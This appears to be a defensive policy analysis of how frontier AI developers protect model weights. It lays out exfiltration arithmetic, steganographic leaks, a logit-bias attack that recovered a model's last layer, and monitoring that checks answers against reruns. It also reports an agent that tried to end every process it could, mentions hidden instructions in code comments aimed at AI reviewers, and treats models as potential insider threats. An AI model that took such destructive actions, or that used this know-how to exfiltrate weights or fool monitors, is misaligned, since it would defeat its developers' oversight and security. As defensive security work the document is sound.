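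An agent can do damage without trying to steal anything. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. The company saw failures that its earlier tests had missed, paused access, and restored it after adding monitoring of the model's whole sequence of actions. IT Brief New Zealand reports that in one case the model found many stuck processes and issued a command to end every process it had permission to end in its computing environment. The command timed out, but the damage it could have done depended entirely on the agent's permissions. Similarly, an agent told to free up disk space could delete checkpoints or move them to a less secure machine if its permissions allowed it.

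Each agent should have its own account, linked to a named person and with narrower permissions than theirs. An agent running under a researcher's own account has all of that researcher's access, and its actions are hard to tell apart from the researcher's in the log. The agent should not be able to read raw weights, change permissions or act as the second person in an approval. Each approval needs a physical touch of the security key, because an earlier login doesn't show that a person is still present.

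Agents that write training code are harder to restrict, because their code has to run beside the weights. Human approval of every job works only on a small scale. If 50 agents each submit 20 jobs a day and each review takes five minutes, reviewing them all takes 83 hours a day, or about ten people's work. The provider will do better to run the code on machines that can't send data out, use the sandboxes that Appendix 4.4 requires, and save human review for jobs that need an exception.

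### Outside evaluators

Appendix 3.4 requires adequate access for the teams that evaluate a model, and Appendix 3.5 extends this to independent evaluators. Where appropriate, the access includes activations (the intermediate numbers a model computes), gradients (how a small change in each weight would affect the model's error) and logits (the model's raw scores for each possible next word). The list doesn't mention raw weights, but the data it does mention can reveal them.

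A layer of a model typically multiplies its input x by a matrix of weights W, giving y = Wx. An evaluator who records x and y for enough linearly independent inputs can arrange them as the columns of two matrices, X and Y, and calculate W = YX⁻¹. If x and y each contain 10,000 numbers, the evaluator needs 10,000 recorded pairs, or 200 million numbers, to recover the layer's 100 million weights. Rounding adds errors, but more recordings reduce them. This method requires taking out more data than the weight file contains, but it works through an interface that looks hardened. A provider can reduce the risk by running the evaluators' analysis where the model runs and releasing only the results.

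Samwald and colleagues anticipate the conflict between access and security. They tell providers to consider the security risks of deeper access, require evaluators to have suitable information security, and keep the background checks in Appendix 4.4. Point (4) refers to "people", not employees, so an evaluator with non-hardened access counts towards the limit.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the six people received company equipment and access to internal tools similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Such access doesn't necessarily include the weight files, because a developer that follows point (1) keeps most of its own employees away from them too.

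In November, OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the company's list of resources that assessors may receive, which includes "model checkpoints". Access to a checkpoint may only mean running it, however:

- **METR** will sample checkpoints from a large training run, which means generating outputs from them.
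- **Apollo Research** will get selected unreleased models and checkpoints, with the tools and computing power to test them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working inside OpenAI for four months under "scoped rules of access".
- **Goodfire** will analyse the models' internals, so it presumably needs activations at least.
- **Transluce** will have six weeks with a handful of models, including their unedited reasoning. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* specifies that its staff will use devices that OpenAI supplies, and that OpenAI must approve each person. Transluce says this is not comparable to employee-like access.

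None of these descriptions includes a promise of raw weight files. The terms for METR and Transluce suggest running the models, while those for Apollo and Goodfire are more compatible with direct access.

Evaluators have good reasons to want more access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that they need the same access as employees, because tests just before release miss dangers that arise earlier in development. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, has said that reproducing a test may require the weights, according to EconoTimes. But a second evaluator can usually repeat a test on the provider's servers if the provider keeps the same checkpoint. The provider can include the weights' fingerprint in an attestation to show that it hasn't substituted another model. Much of an evaluator's work also depends on documents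 and data. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared a private version of its report and extensive other non-public data. METR agreed that catastrophic risks were low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Appendix 3.5 forbids providers to store or analyse the inputs and outputs of external tests without the evaluators' express permission, but a security team would inspect those outputs for stolen weights. The provider can log who connected, when, to which model version and how much data came out, without keeping the contents. If an evaluator needs to take out unusually large amounts of data, the evaluator and provider should agree in advance on who may inspect it.

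## Hardening the interfaces that use the weights

People with permission to use a model reach it through software, which determines what data can leave. Points (2) and (3) of Appendix 4.3 require the provider to review that software for flaws and harden it against exfiltration, for example by limiting its output. Output limits protect weights unusually well because the weight file is enormous and a model's answers are short. They are much less effective at stopping a competitor from training an imitation model on those answers.

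### What each interface should permit

Point (2) covers "any software interfaces with access to model parameters", including internal tools as well as the public service. A reasonable way to harden each main type of interface is as follows.

| Interface | Permits | Refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Serving software | Prompts of limited length, a few settings, finished answers | Users' own code, file paths, choice of random seed, detailed scores for possible next words |
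| Training framework | Approved jobs that write encrypted checkpoints to registered storage | Internet connections, checkpoints saved anywhere else |
| Fine-tuning service | Example data in a fixed format, use of the tuned model through the serving software | Customers' training code, download of tuned weights |
| Interpretability tools | Approved analyses that run beside the model and return small results | Bulk export of activations or gradients |
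| Debugging tools | Fixed statistics, error reports without memory contents | Remote login, raw memory dumps |

An intruder on a server can also leak data through the timing or length of the server's replies. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) therefore advises providers to send replies at a steady pace and to pad or cut them to standard lengths. It also recommends that every outgoing message match an incoming request, so that a hijacked server can't send data unprompted.

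Fine-tuning services need to block adapter downloads because adapters are too small for an output limit to protect. The essay *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* calculates that a 100 MB adapter could be copied out in 2.4 hours over a connection limited to 1 GB a day.

Interpretability tools, by contrast, can produce more data in normal use than the weights contain. If a model has 100 layers that each produce 10,000 two-byte activations per token, it generates 2 MB of activations per token. Exporting the activations for 500,000 tokens, about five short books, would move 1 TB. An export limit high enough to allow this would also allow the theft of a 1 TB model. These tools therefore have to run inside the protected area, like the outside evaluators' analysis.

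Training jobs write far more data than any useful limit on outbound data would allow, so their checkpoint storage also belongs inside the protected area. Copies for another site still have to leave that area. *Security Architecture*, part of a proposed standard for defending AI models against the most capable states, would use encrypted physical media for transfers above the limit.

A list of approved internet destinations is a weak substitute for a limit on outbound data. Willison (2026) describes an attack on an AI agent that could contact only approved addresses, one of which was Anthropic's API. The attackers gave the agent their own Anthropic API key and had it upload files to their account.

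### How long a theft takes under a limit

At 1 gigabit per second, a 1 TB file leaves in about 2.2 hours. At 1 MB per second it takes about 11.6 days.

An intruder can also send the weights out disguised as text. A model with a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens can convey at most about 17.6 bits, or 2.2 bytes, per token, so sending the whole weight file would take about 450 billion tokens. One account capped at 10 million tokens a day would take about 125 years to receive that many, but a service that emits a trillion tokens a day sends that many in about half a day.

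These figures assume that the intruder controls the server and can choose every output token, which would produce gibberish. A customer with only an account receives the model's ordinary answers, which do not contain the weights file no matter how many the customer collects.

Compression shortens all these times. Cloudflare's *Unweight* reports making a model 22% smaller with no loss of quality, by exploiting regularities in how 16-bit weights are stored. A thief can accept some damage and repair it later, which allows much stronger compression. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) replaced groups of weights with entries from a small shared table, then trained the damaged model further to restore its abilities.

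Their results varied with the model. They compressed a model with 1.5 billion weights from 16 bits per weight to 1.15, and its score on a general-knowledge test fell only from 56.5% to 54.9%. A model with 7 billion weights dropped from 70.5% to 48.5% at about 1.5 bits, but it received only a twentieth as much repair training. They also suggest that a model with 70 billion weights might still work when compressed to 0.1 bits per weight, but they measured only how closely its compressed weights matched the originals, not its performance.

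The table applies two of these levels to the trillion-weight model from earlier sections, which uses one byte per weight.

| Route out | Full file, 1 TB | 1.15 bits per weight, 144 GB | 0.1 bits per weight, 12.5 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connection at 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 19 minutes | 100 seconds |
| Connection at 1 MB per second | 11.6 days | 1.7 days | 3.5 hours |
| One account, 10 million tokens a day | 125 years | 18 years | 1.6 years |
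| Whole service, a trillion tokens a day | 11 hours | 1.6 hours | 8 minutes |

Nobody has shown that a model this large still works at either level. But if one does, a provider that sets its limits by the size of the original file has no margin, so 144 GB is a safer planning figure than 1 TB.

### Where the limits belong

A limit on each account stops a single user from collecting much, but thieves can open more accounts. About 45,500 accounts at the cap of 10 million tokens could together receive the full file in a day. The provider should verify the identity of heavy users and count linked accounts together. It should also enforce the limit on a separate machine from the serving software, because an intruder who controls that software can switch off any limit inside it.

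Limiting how much data each server can send out reduces the damage from one hijacked server. If 2,000 servers together generate a trillion tokens a day, each sends out about 1.1 GB. A cap of 3 GB a day per server leaves room for busy periods, and one server would need 333 days to leak 1 TB. But an attacker who exploited a flaw shared by all 2,000 servers could leak 1 TB in four hours.

The provider therefore needs to limit total traffic at the edge of the network, but a large public service can't set a tight limit. Normal traffic in this example is 2.2 TB a day, more than twice the size of the file. If the busiest hour carries three times the average, a fixed speed limit has to allow a rate of 6.6 TB a day, and an intruder could send the file through the spare capacity in about five and a half hours. Adding a daily allowance only 10% above expected traffic would extend this to four and a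 half days, but the intruder could still send the compressed 144 GB version in about 16 hours.

An edge limit is much more effective around a research cluster with no public users. If staff need to take out only 1 GB of results a day and the limit is set at that level, copying out the full file would take 2.7 years, and the 144 GB version would take 144 days. Developers often keep their most capable models on such clusters for months before launch, so the limit works best for the most valuable weights.

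*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), which includes *Security Architecture*, aims to stop even the top-priority operations of leading states. Its control *SC-7(10) Prevent Exfiltration* calls for hardware that physically caps how fast data can leave, even if every program inside the boundary is compromised. The standard warns that this works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave; otherwise, the provider needs other controls. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) includes an early version of outbound limits.

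Providers can tighten the limit by sending less data. They can keep a model's private reasoning inside the boundary and send only the final answer. They can also compress the answers by running a smaller, less sensitive model on both sides of the boundary to predict the next token, so that only the corrections have to cross. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* starts from a rough estimate of 1 TB of text a day and a 1 TB model. With those figures, an edge limit gives about one day's protection. Standard compression with a language model extends this to about five days. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, doubled the compression with adapters trained on particular subjects, which would give about ten days. Asking the model to rewrite its answers more briefly could give about 20 days, but customers would get different text.

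Greenblatt's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024), an early detailed case for limiting uploads, gave about a 25% chance that limits could cheaply prevent any theft short of a physical break-in, and a 60% chance that they would be a useful line of defence with some effort. In a later note, Greenblatt found the strategy somewhat less compelling because developers had begun to favour smaller models, which take less time to upload. The claim that limits are useful looks sound for public services, where they mainly give the security team time to react. The stronger claim is also plausible for isolated research clusters.

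### Weights hidden in ordinary answers

A careful intruder would avoid gibberish and hide the weights in answers that look normal, for example by choosing between synonyms. This technique is called steganography. Brown and colleagues estimate the number of days it would take as

T = (M × c) / (E × N × s)

where M is the model's size in bits, c is the fraction left after compression, E is the number of bits each account receives per day, N is the number of accounts the thief controls and s is the share of the output that can carry hidden data.

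The estimates assume a model with 1.8 trillion weights at 16 bits each, 200,000 accounts, and weight data hidden in 10% of the output data. If every account receives ten pages of text a day, extracting the uncompressed model takes 6,000 days. Compressing it to a thirty-second of its size reduces this to 188 days. For the compressed model, extraction takes under four days with one image per account per day, and about four and a half hours with half an hour of speech per account per day.

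Brown and colleagues also assume a 0.1% chance of detection each day. A thief stealing the uncompressed model would then almost certainly fail, while one stealing the compressed model would succeed 83% of the time using text alone. The 83% figure is probably too high, because they keep the daily risk the same however much data leaves, and assume more compression than their tests show is possible without a clear loss of quality. The effect of images and speech doesn't depend on those assumptions. A provider should generate images and speech on separate machines that hold no language-model weights, and let the language model's servers send out only text.

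Checking the answers themselves can slow the leak much further. In the system Rinberg and colleagues proposed in 2025, a gateway records each prompt, the answer and the random seed that determined the model's choices. An isolated server then reruns a secret random sample of the prompts on a trusted copy of the model. The same seed should produce almost the same tokens, so an intruder who alters tokens to hide data in them leaves mismatches. Checking an answer takes less computing time than generating it, because the server can process all its tokens at once.

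Some mismatches occur without tampering because processors round numbers slightly differently from run to run, and an intruder can hide data among them. In a test on a model with 30 billion weights, the checks left less than 0.5% of the original capacity for hidden data and wrongly flagged under 1% of legitimate tokens. With 1,000 GB of traffic a day, stealing a 1 TB model would then take over 200 days instead of about one. This estimate assumes that the checking server and the records are secure and that the intruder has no other way to send data out. An intruder who is willing to be caught can also ignore the checks and send everything at once, so the provider still needs a hard limit on outgoing data.

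If the weights leak anyway, a watermark can help trace them. Brown and colleagues changed some weights slightly to encode the server and time of each copy, which took a tenth of a second on one processor. The mark survived ordinary fine-tuning, but they didn't test it against someone trying to remove it. The provider could use the mark and the register of copies to identify which machine to investigate.

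### Rebuilding a model from its answers

An outsider with no access to the servers can try to work out the weights by querying the model. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) tried this on commercial models and recovered the last layer of two. With OpenAI's permission, they used two features of its programming interface. One returned the log-probabilities of the five most likely next tokens. The other let users add a bias to any token's score.

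1. The attacker sends a prompt and adds a large bias B to four tokens, which pushes them into the top five beside a reference token R.
2. The interface returns the log-probability y of each. The difference between the original scores z of token i and the reference token is then zᵢ − z_R = yᵢ − y_R − B. Repeating this across the vocabulary gives a full list of relative scores for that prompt.
3. The attacker does the same for many prompts and arranges the lists as columns of a matrix.
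4. The model's last layer calculates each list as z = Wg, where g contains h internal numbers and W is the layer's matrix of weights. Since h is far smaller than the vocabulary, every column after roughly the first h is a combination of earlier ones. The number of independent columns reveals h, the model's width.
5. A standard decomposition of the matrix then gives W, multiplied by an unknown h × h matrix.

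Carlini and colleagues recovered the whole last layer of OpenAI's ada model for $4 and of babbage for $12. For two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, they recovered only the layer's width, for $200 and $800, and estimated that recovering the whole layer would cost $2,000 and $8,000. OpenAI confirmed that the widths were right. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. Withholding log-probabilities alone would not have stopped it, because the best version of the attack without them still worked, though it needed 3.7 queries per score instead of 0.25.

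The last layer is a small part of a model. In a trillion-weight model with a width of 16,000 and a vocabulary of 200,000, it would have 3.2 billion weights, or 0.3% of the total. Khilar (2026), in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, argues that the attack has gone no further because the model's answers don't contain enough information about the layers below. In one small test model, 87.5% of the weights in an inner matrix could change without affecting any output, so no number of queries could reveal them. This has not been proved for full-size models. Khilar also tested random noise as a defence and found that it made the recovered layer less accurate, but the model's width remained visible at every noise level tried.

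A thief doesn't need the original weights, however, if another set gives similar answers. In distillation, the imitator trains a new model on the answers of an existing one. *Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024) used this method to closely imitate, at low cost, commercial embedding models from OpenAI and Cohere, which turn text into lists of numbers for search engines. General-purpose models are harder to imitate, and Brown and colleagues note that distilled versions typically perform significantly worse than the originals.

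Output limits offer little protection against distillation. An imitator who wants a million answers of 1,000 tokens each could collect them in 100 days from one account capped at 10 million tokens a day, or in ten days from ten accounts. Under the same cap, one account would need over a century to extract a 1 TB file. A cap low enough to stop the imitator would also stop many paying customers, so providers have to look for suspicious patterns of questions across accounts. Rinberg and colleagues say that distillation needs an entirely different set of defences.

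Point (3) aims to reduce "the risk of model parameter exfiltration". This clearly covers hiding weights in answers and recovering a model's last layer, since both give the attacker actual weights. Distillation probably falls outside it, because the imitator creates new weights without obtaining the originals. Appendix 4.3 concerns access to the weights themselves, although Commitment 6 also mentions "model theft", which could describe distillation. The SL5 standard is broader, since its *Threat Model* includes outputs that someone could use to distil a model among the assets to protect.

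### What automated code review can find

The automated review that point (2) accepts must be at least as strict as the strictest one the provider uses for other sensitive code. For example, if a company runs a demanding scanner on its payment system, the scanner it runs on the software that loads weights must be at least as demanding. The comparison is only with the provider's own practice, so a company with poor reviews everywhere could meet the wording, but it would still have to meet its Security Goal. Samwald and colleagues set no interval for these reviews, but interface code changes constantly, so it makes sense to review each change before it goes live.

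Conventional scanners are good at finding known patterns, such as outdated libraries, passwords left in the code and file formats that can run hidden commands when a program opens them. Some also trace data through a program and can warn when a function that reads weights passes its results to a network connection. As of 2026, language models can also interpret what the code is meant to do. They can compare a change with a written rule, such as a ban on returning raw activations, and flag a new debugging option that breaks it. In 2025, Anthropic was using Claude to help review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files, while requiring additional reviews for some other changes.

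A review that looks for coding errors would have missed the attack on the last layer. The log-probabilities and the bias setting both worked as intended, and customers had legitimate uses for them, but using them together caused the leak. People who know how attackers extract weights should review the design whenever an interface gains a new output or setting, even though the Code would accept an automated check.

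Automated review is also less independent when AI writes the code. A model may miss its own mistakes when it reviews code it wrote, and an attacker can hide instructions to the reviewing model in a code comment. Because a model could act as an insider threat, it should not give final approval to changes in the interfaces that guard its own weights. The provider can use a different model as a second reviewer and require a person to approve changes to the small part of the code that handles weights directly.

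Code review covers only the code as written, but leaks can also come from settings, outside libraries and the programs that run on the GPUs, so the provider also has to test its defences in practice. It can plant known flaws in proposed changes and count how many the reviewers catch. If they catch 45 out of 50, and real changes introduce 20 flaws a year, about two a year will get through, or more if the real flaws are subtler. *SC-7(10) Prevent Exfiltration* also requires regular attempts to take data out. Trying this with a harmless file the size of the compressed weights would show whether the limits hold at each interface and how much data leaves before anyone responds.

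## What frontier developers say they do

Outsiders can't inspect a developer's key service or storage logs, so most of what they know about its controls comes from documents the developer publishes. These documents leave out some details because a full description would help a thief, so a control that is missing from a public summary may still be in place.

### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) is both the company's public summary under the Code and the safety framework that California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires. Its security section groups OpenAI's controls under almost the same headings as Appendices 4.2 to 4.5 of the Code: protecting weights, hardening interfaces, insider threats and security assurance.

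OpenAI says it encrypts weights at rest and in transit, and monitors them continuously. Its access controls include multi-factor authentication and detailed logs. They also require approval by more than one party, which goes beyond Appendix 4. Only authorised staff may access the weights through interfaces, and the company rate-limits that access and regularly reviews who has it. The sites that host the weights have entry controls and inspections. Models run in sandboxes that restrict outbound traffic by default.

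OpenAI calls the list non-exhaustive. The list doesn't mention a register of copies, the strength of OpenAI's encryption, or where OpenAI keeps the keys. It also doesn't mention confidential computing or a rule that servers decrypt weights only into memory, so the summary doesn't explain how OpenAI protects a running model from someone who controls the server.

Some of the wording is too loose to test. A rate limit could apply to the number of requests or the amount of data, but only a limit on data determines how long it takes to copy the weights out. A "regular" review could be monthly or every two years, while the Code requires one at least every six months. OpenAI also writes that it "may" monitor and log the granting of access, which is not a commitment to do so.

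The company also cites ISO 27001 certification and SOC 2 Type II audits. In a SOC 2 Type II audit, an outside firm tests whether a company's controls worked over a period of months, which provides useful evidence that, for example, access reviews took place. But the company itself describes the controls that the auditor tests, and neither standard has specific requirements for model weights.

OpenAI doesn't name the attackers its security is designed to withstand, so readers can't compare its security goal with the Code's minimum. It is also a little unclear which models the security measures cover. OpenAI applies its risk assessment and mitigation processes to models it has deployed externally, and "in some cases internally", whereas the Code's duty to protect weights begins with the large pre-training run. But the security section refers to "our frontier models", which probably includes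 those still in development.

### Anthropic

Anthropic describes its practices in several documents. It announced its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before the California law took effect, to explain how it protects weights and responds to safety incidents. Its older Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary and can go further than the law.

The compliance framework seems to have grown since then. The announcement said it covered cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, and sabotage and loss of control. By July 2026, Anthropic's Transparency Hub had added harmful manipulation, one of the four risks that every signatory must assess under the Code. Anthropic says the framework is how it complies with the California law "and other regulatory requirements", which presumably include the Code.

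According to its security reports, Anthropic activated AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) in May 2025. ASL-3 is a set of stronger protections for models that might help people with basic scientific training make weapons. The company added more than 100 security controls and reported that 5.2% of its employees worked in security or related roles. To access weights, employees must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. Their access expires automatically.

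Anthropic called its limits on outbound data "preliminary" and considered them more experimental than its other controls. To set them, it had to find out how data was leaving its systems, which also improved its ability to detect intruders. It expected to lower the limits over time and thought it might eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection. It also admitted that its controls had exceptions and bypasses, which it was working to reduce.

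A risk report that Anthropic published in February 2026 describes ten notable controls:

- Only approved devices that Anthropic manages can log in to systems containing weights.
- Cloud storage policies prevent anyone from writing weights to locations outside the security perimeter.
- Privileged cloud accounts have to log in again every hour.
- Sensitive systems reject requests from unapproved network locations, even if the login details are valid.
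- The other six are outbound limits, two-person approval, hardware security keys, approved software only on employee devices, separation between networks, and central monitoring.

Hourly logins do little against a thief unless the outbound limit also holds, because an hour is long enough to copy 4.5 TB over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. The limit is more effective for larger files, and Anthropic describes its weights as "multi-terabyte". At 1 MB per second, a 3 TB file would take about 35 days to copy out, three times as long as the 1 TB file in the earlier examples.

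### What Anthropic has changed since 2025

In the February report, Anthropic said that earlier versions of its policy had set both security goals and specific lists of required controls, and that it had found the lists "overly rigid". It kept the goals and the two levels of protection but dropped the lists, so outsiders now have less to check the company against. The Code is similarly flexible, but a signatory must explain each departure from the Code's list to a regulator.

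The controls have become stricter. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company concluded in early April that its exposure was growing faster than its defences. Its new Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and its staff were using AI agents on a scale that its access and monitoring systems weren't built for. Anthropic made security the priority for the whole company and temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work.

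Anthropic says fewer people and programs now have standing access to systems that contain weights. It doesn't say how many accounts had this access before or after the change, so the size of the reduction is unclear. Its computing clusters block all outbound traffic by default, and internal services must verify each other's identity before they communicate.

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, an archive of past goals, gives a rare indication of which security controls were still missing. In February 2026, the company's candidates for ambitious security projects included studying whether it could fully adopt confidential computing throughout a model's development. Another was a trial in which everyone, including researchers, would work with models only through programming interfaces, with no direct access to the raw weights. The first project is close to point (5) of Appendix 4.2,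 and the second to a full version of the hardened interfaces in Appendix 4.3.

Anthropic chose two other projects over the proposed study of whether it could fully adopt confidential computing. Because the study was about full adoption, Anthropic may already use confidential computing in some places, but it would not have needed the study if it already protected every stage this way.

One of the chosen projects simulated research under extreme security on a small scale, including the use of isolated networks. In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By 19 October, it had built prototypes and measured how much they slowed its work, and it planned to run some models for users or staff in isolated environments "in the near future". It had done little work on the matching physical security.

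The other project can check that an answer came from a particular set of weights. It is meant to detect a model that someone has secretly altered or replaced, so it protects the integrity of the weights more than their secrecy.

In October, Anthropic also added goals for the physical security of data centres and the security of the underlying machines, because it is building its own data centres and running more servers without a cloud company's software underneath. Cloud companies have provided much of its physical security until now, and Anthropic will have to take over more of that work. It aims to complete a strong majority of its planned security improvements by July 2027.

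The purpose of weight security has also widened. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists it alongside sandboxing as a measure that can block harmful actions by the company's own models.

### Attackers that ASL-3 leaves out

Anthropic designed ASL-3 to protect weights against most attackers, including criminal groups and corporate spies. It excludes state programmes that specifically target the company, and about ten non-state groups with state-level resources and the ability to develop attacks based on unknown software flaws. ASL-3 may cover the Code's minimum outside attacker, because that attacker has far less money than a state, but a group with a budget of €1 million might also find or buy an unknown flaw.

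Anthropic's ASL-3 standard does not cover "sophisticated insiders", whom Anthropic defines as people who have persistent access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. This includes every engineer with a legitimate reason to use those systems. The Code requires every Security Goal to cover insiders, so ASL-3 on its own would not be an adequate goal for a signatory. Anthropic may set a higher goal in the documents it gives to the AI Office. Two-person approval and expiring permissions make theft harder for these insiders, even though Anthropic doesn't promise to stop them.

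### The dispute over cloud partners

The definition of an insider was also central to a public dispute in late 2025 about whether Anthropic was meeting its own standard. Anthropic sells its main models directly and through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so the weights run on machines that other companies control. All three also develop their own AI models.

Critics argued that senior staff at a cloud company could probably access weights on its servers. Under ASL-3, Anthropic promised strong protection against corporate espionage teams, with no exception for teams employed by a partner. The policy did exclude sophisticated insiders, but critics read this exclusion as covering only Anthropic's own staff, not a partner's, because it referred to "internal employees".

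Anthropic replied briefly that a revision of the policy on 14 May 2025 had already addressed the concern by excluding sophisticated insiders. An Anthropic employee replied more fully, giving a personal impression that the company was highly protected against the groups it had listed, including partners' employees who could physically reach the machines but had no authorised access to the weights. The employee had not followed every detail of how Anthropic checked its partners' controls. The employee added that Anthropic would still treat a theft by an excluded attacker as a security incident.

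In its May 2025 report, Anthropic also required its partners to have equivalent controls, including multi-factor authentication, protection against insiders, audit logs, penetration tests and an approval process for access to deployed models. These requirements are sensible, but the report doesn't describe how Anthropic verifies that partners meet them, and a partner's most senior administrators may be able to change the systems that enforce the controls.

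The critics had the better reading of the 2025 text. Anthropic plausibly meant to count a cloud company's administrators as insiders, but a reader could not have known that from the policy. The February 2026 version fits Anthropic's position better because it no longer ties the exclusion to Anthropic's own employees.

This argument would not help a provider under the Code, because the provider's Security Goal has to cover insiders, and a cloud administrator who already has access fits best in that group. A provider in this position needs either technical protection against the cloud company, such as confidential computing with keys the provider controls, or strong evidence that no single administrator can reach the weights.

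### Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI

Most of the other developers give more detail about when they would strengthen security than about how they would do it. In version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, Google DeepMind sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and recommends a RAND security level for models that reach them. The levels are higher for models that could speed up or automate AI research than for those that could help with weapons or cyberattacks. The levels indicate how strong the protection is meant to be, but not which controls are in place.

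In its Frontier Governance Framework of February 2025, Microsoft says it would encrypt the weights of any model it rates as high-risk, restrict access mainly to core research, safety and security teams, and have testers simulate attempts to steal the weights. It expects that critical-risk models would also need tamper-resistant workstations and physical limits on bandwidth between the weights and the outside world. These plans relate to encryption, hardened interfaces and the number of people with access, but they depend on Microsoft's own risk ratings, whereas the Code's controls apply to all systemic-risk models that Commitment 6 covers.

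Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework, also from February 2025, relies on AWS infrastructure. Amazon trains and runs its frontier models on servers built on the Nitro System, in isolated networks with detailed traffic logs. It says Nitro provides confidential computing across its fleet. This makes Amazon the clearest of these developers on point (5) of Appendix 4.2, though using Nitro doesn't by itself show how well the accelerators protect the weights.

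In its Risk Management Framework of August 2025, xAI commits to security strong enough to stop a motivated non-state attacker from stealing its models. This commitment resembles the Code's minimum for outside attackers, but it sets a target without describing controls.

### Mistral and Meta

Mistral has signed the Code but has published much less about its security. METR's 2025 survey of twelve companies' frontier safety policies did not include Mistral. This may be partly because Mistral lets anyone download many of its models, though it keeps the weights of others secret.

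Meta was not a signatory to the Code in September 2026, but its Frontier AI Framework (version 1.1, July 2025) also describes controls for unreleased models. Meta would not release a model it rates as high-risk, and would limit access to a core research team and protect the model against hacking and exfiltration. If a model reached the critical level, Meta would stop development and allow access only to a small number of experts, with security as strong as was technically feasible and commercially practicable.

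These limits on access have a similar aim to point (4) of Appendix 4.3. The main difference is the commercial condition, which would let Meta use cost to decide how well to protect its most dangerous model, whereas the Code doesn't accept cost alone as a reason for weaker protection.

### OpenAI and Anthropic against the ten points

OpenAI and Anthropic have described enough of their controls to compare them with each point. In the table, "stated" means the company describes a control that matches the main elements of the point, and "partly stated" means the description leaves out an important element. The OpenAI column is based on the company's May 2026 framework, and the Anthropic column is based on the security reports and updates that Anthropic published between May 2025 and October 2026.

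| Point | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 4.2 (1) Register of stored copies | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| 4.2 (2) No copying to unmanaged devices | Partly stated: access controls and monitoring, without a rule on devices | Stated: managed devices only, with limits on where anyone can store weights |
| 4.2 (3) Encryption in transit and at rest | Partly stated: no key strength or key storage | Partly stated: no key strength or key storage |
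| 4.2 (4) Decryption only into memory | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| 4.2 (5) Confidential computing | Not mentioned | Not mentioned as a current control |
| 4.2 (6) Physical access | Stated: entry controls and inspections at hosting sites | Partly stated: office security, with new goals for data centres |
| 4.3 (1) Authorised access only | Partly stated: no interval for reviews | Partly stated: no interval for reviews |
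| 4.3 (2) Review of interface software | Partly stated: general security tests and scans | Partly stated: extra reviews of some code and automated review of infrastructure changes |
| 4.3 (3) Hardened interfaces | Stated: rate limits and restricted outbound traffic | Stated: outbound limits and traffic blocked by default |
| 4.3 (4) Few people with non-hardened access | Partly stated: authorised staff only | Stated: fewer accounts with standing access, but no number |

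Both companies have good reason to withhold some of this information, because a thief would benefit from knowing the exact outbound limit or which administrators can approve a request. They have less reason to leave out the register, the strength of the encryption or the rule on decryption. A thief gains almost nothing from learning that a company keeps a list of its copies and encrypts them with AES-256, so both companies could safely confirm these points.

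By January 2027, Anthropic aims to have comprehensive, central records of all its critical AI development activities, and to use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour. If those records include every checkpoint and where it is stored, they would be close to a register and would meet most of point (1).

### Outside assessments

In *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, Stelling, Yang and colleagues compared the safety and security measures in the Code's third draft with what companies had already published. They searched frontier safety frameworks, model documentation and similar sources from more than a dozen companies, and collected up to five quotations for each measure. For most measures, they found support in documents from at least five companies. They separately list the measures and sub-sections for which they found fewer than three quotations.

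The result weakens the objection that the Code includes measures no company uses. It is much weaker evidence about whether a particular company protects its weights. A quotation may describe a plan or a control that covers only one product, and Stelling and colleagues did not set out to judge compliance. The final Code also replaced the draft they used, and several developers have since published new frameworks.

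The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, publishes an index that grades AI companies. For the Winter 2025 index, a panel of experts reviewed evidence on eight companies in six areas. Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest overall grade, a C+, followed by Google DeepMind with a C, while xAI and Meta got a D. These grades combine many subjects, such as information sharing and plans for controlling future AI, so a company could improve its grade without protecting its weights any better.

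The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compares the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI with the Code's measures. For Anthropic and OpenAI, it uses their voluntary policies from spring 2025. Both companies published their compliance frameworks later, so the comparison can't show how well those frameworks match Appendix 4.

Neither assessment involved testing a company's systems, so both are better evidence of what developers are willing to put in writing than of how hard their weights are to steal.

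### What recent incidents reveal

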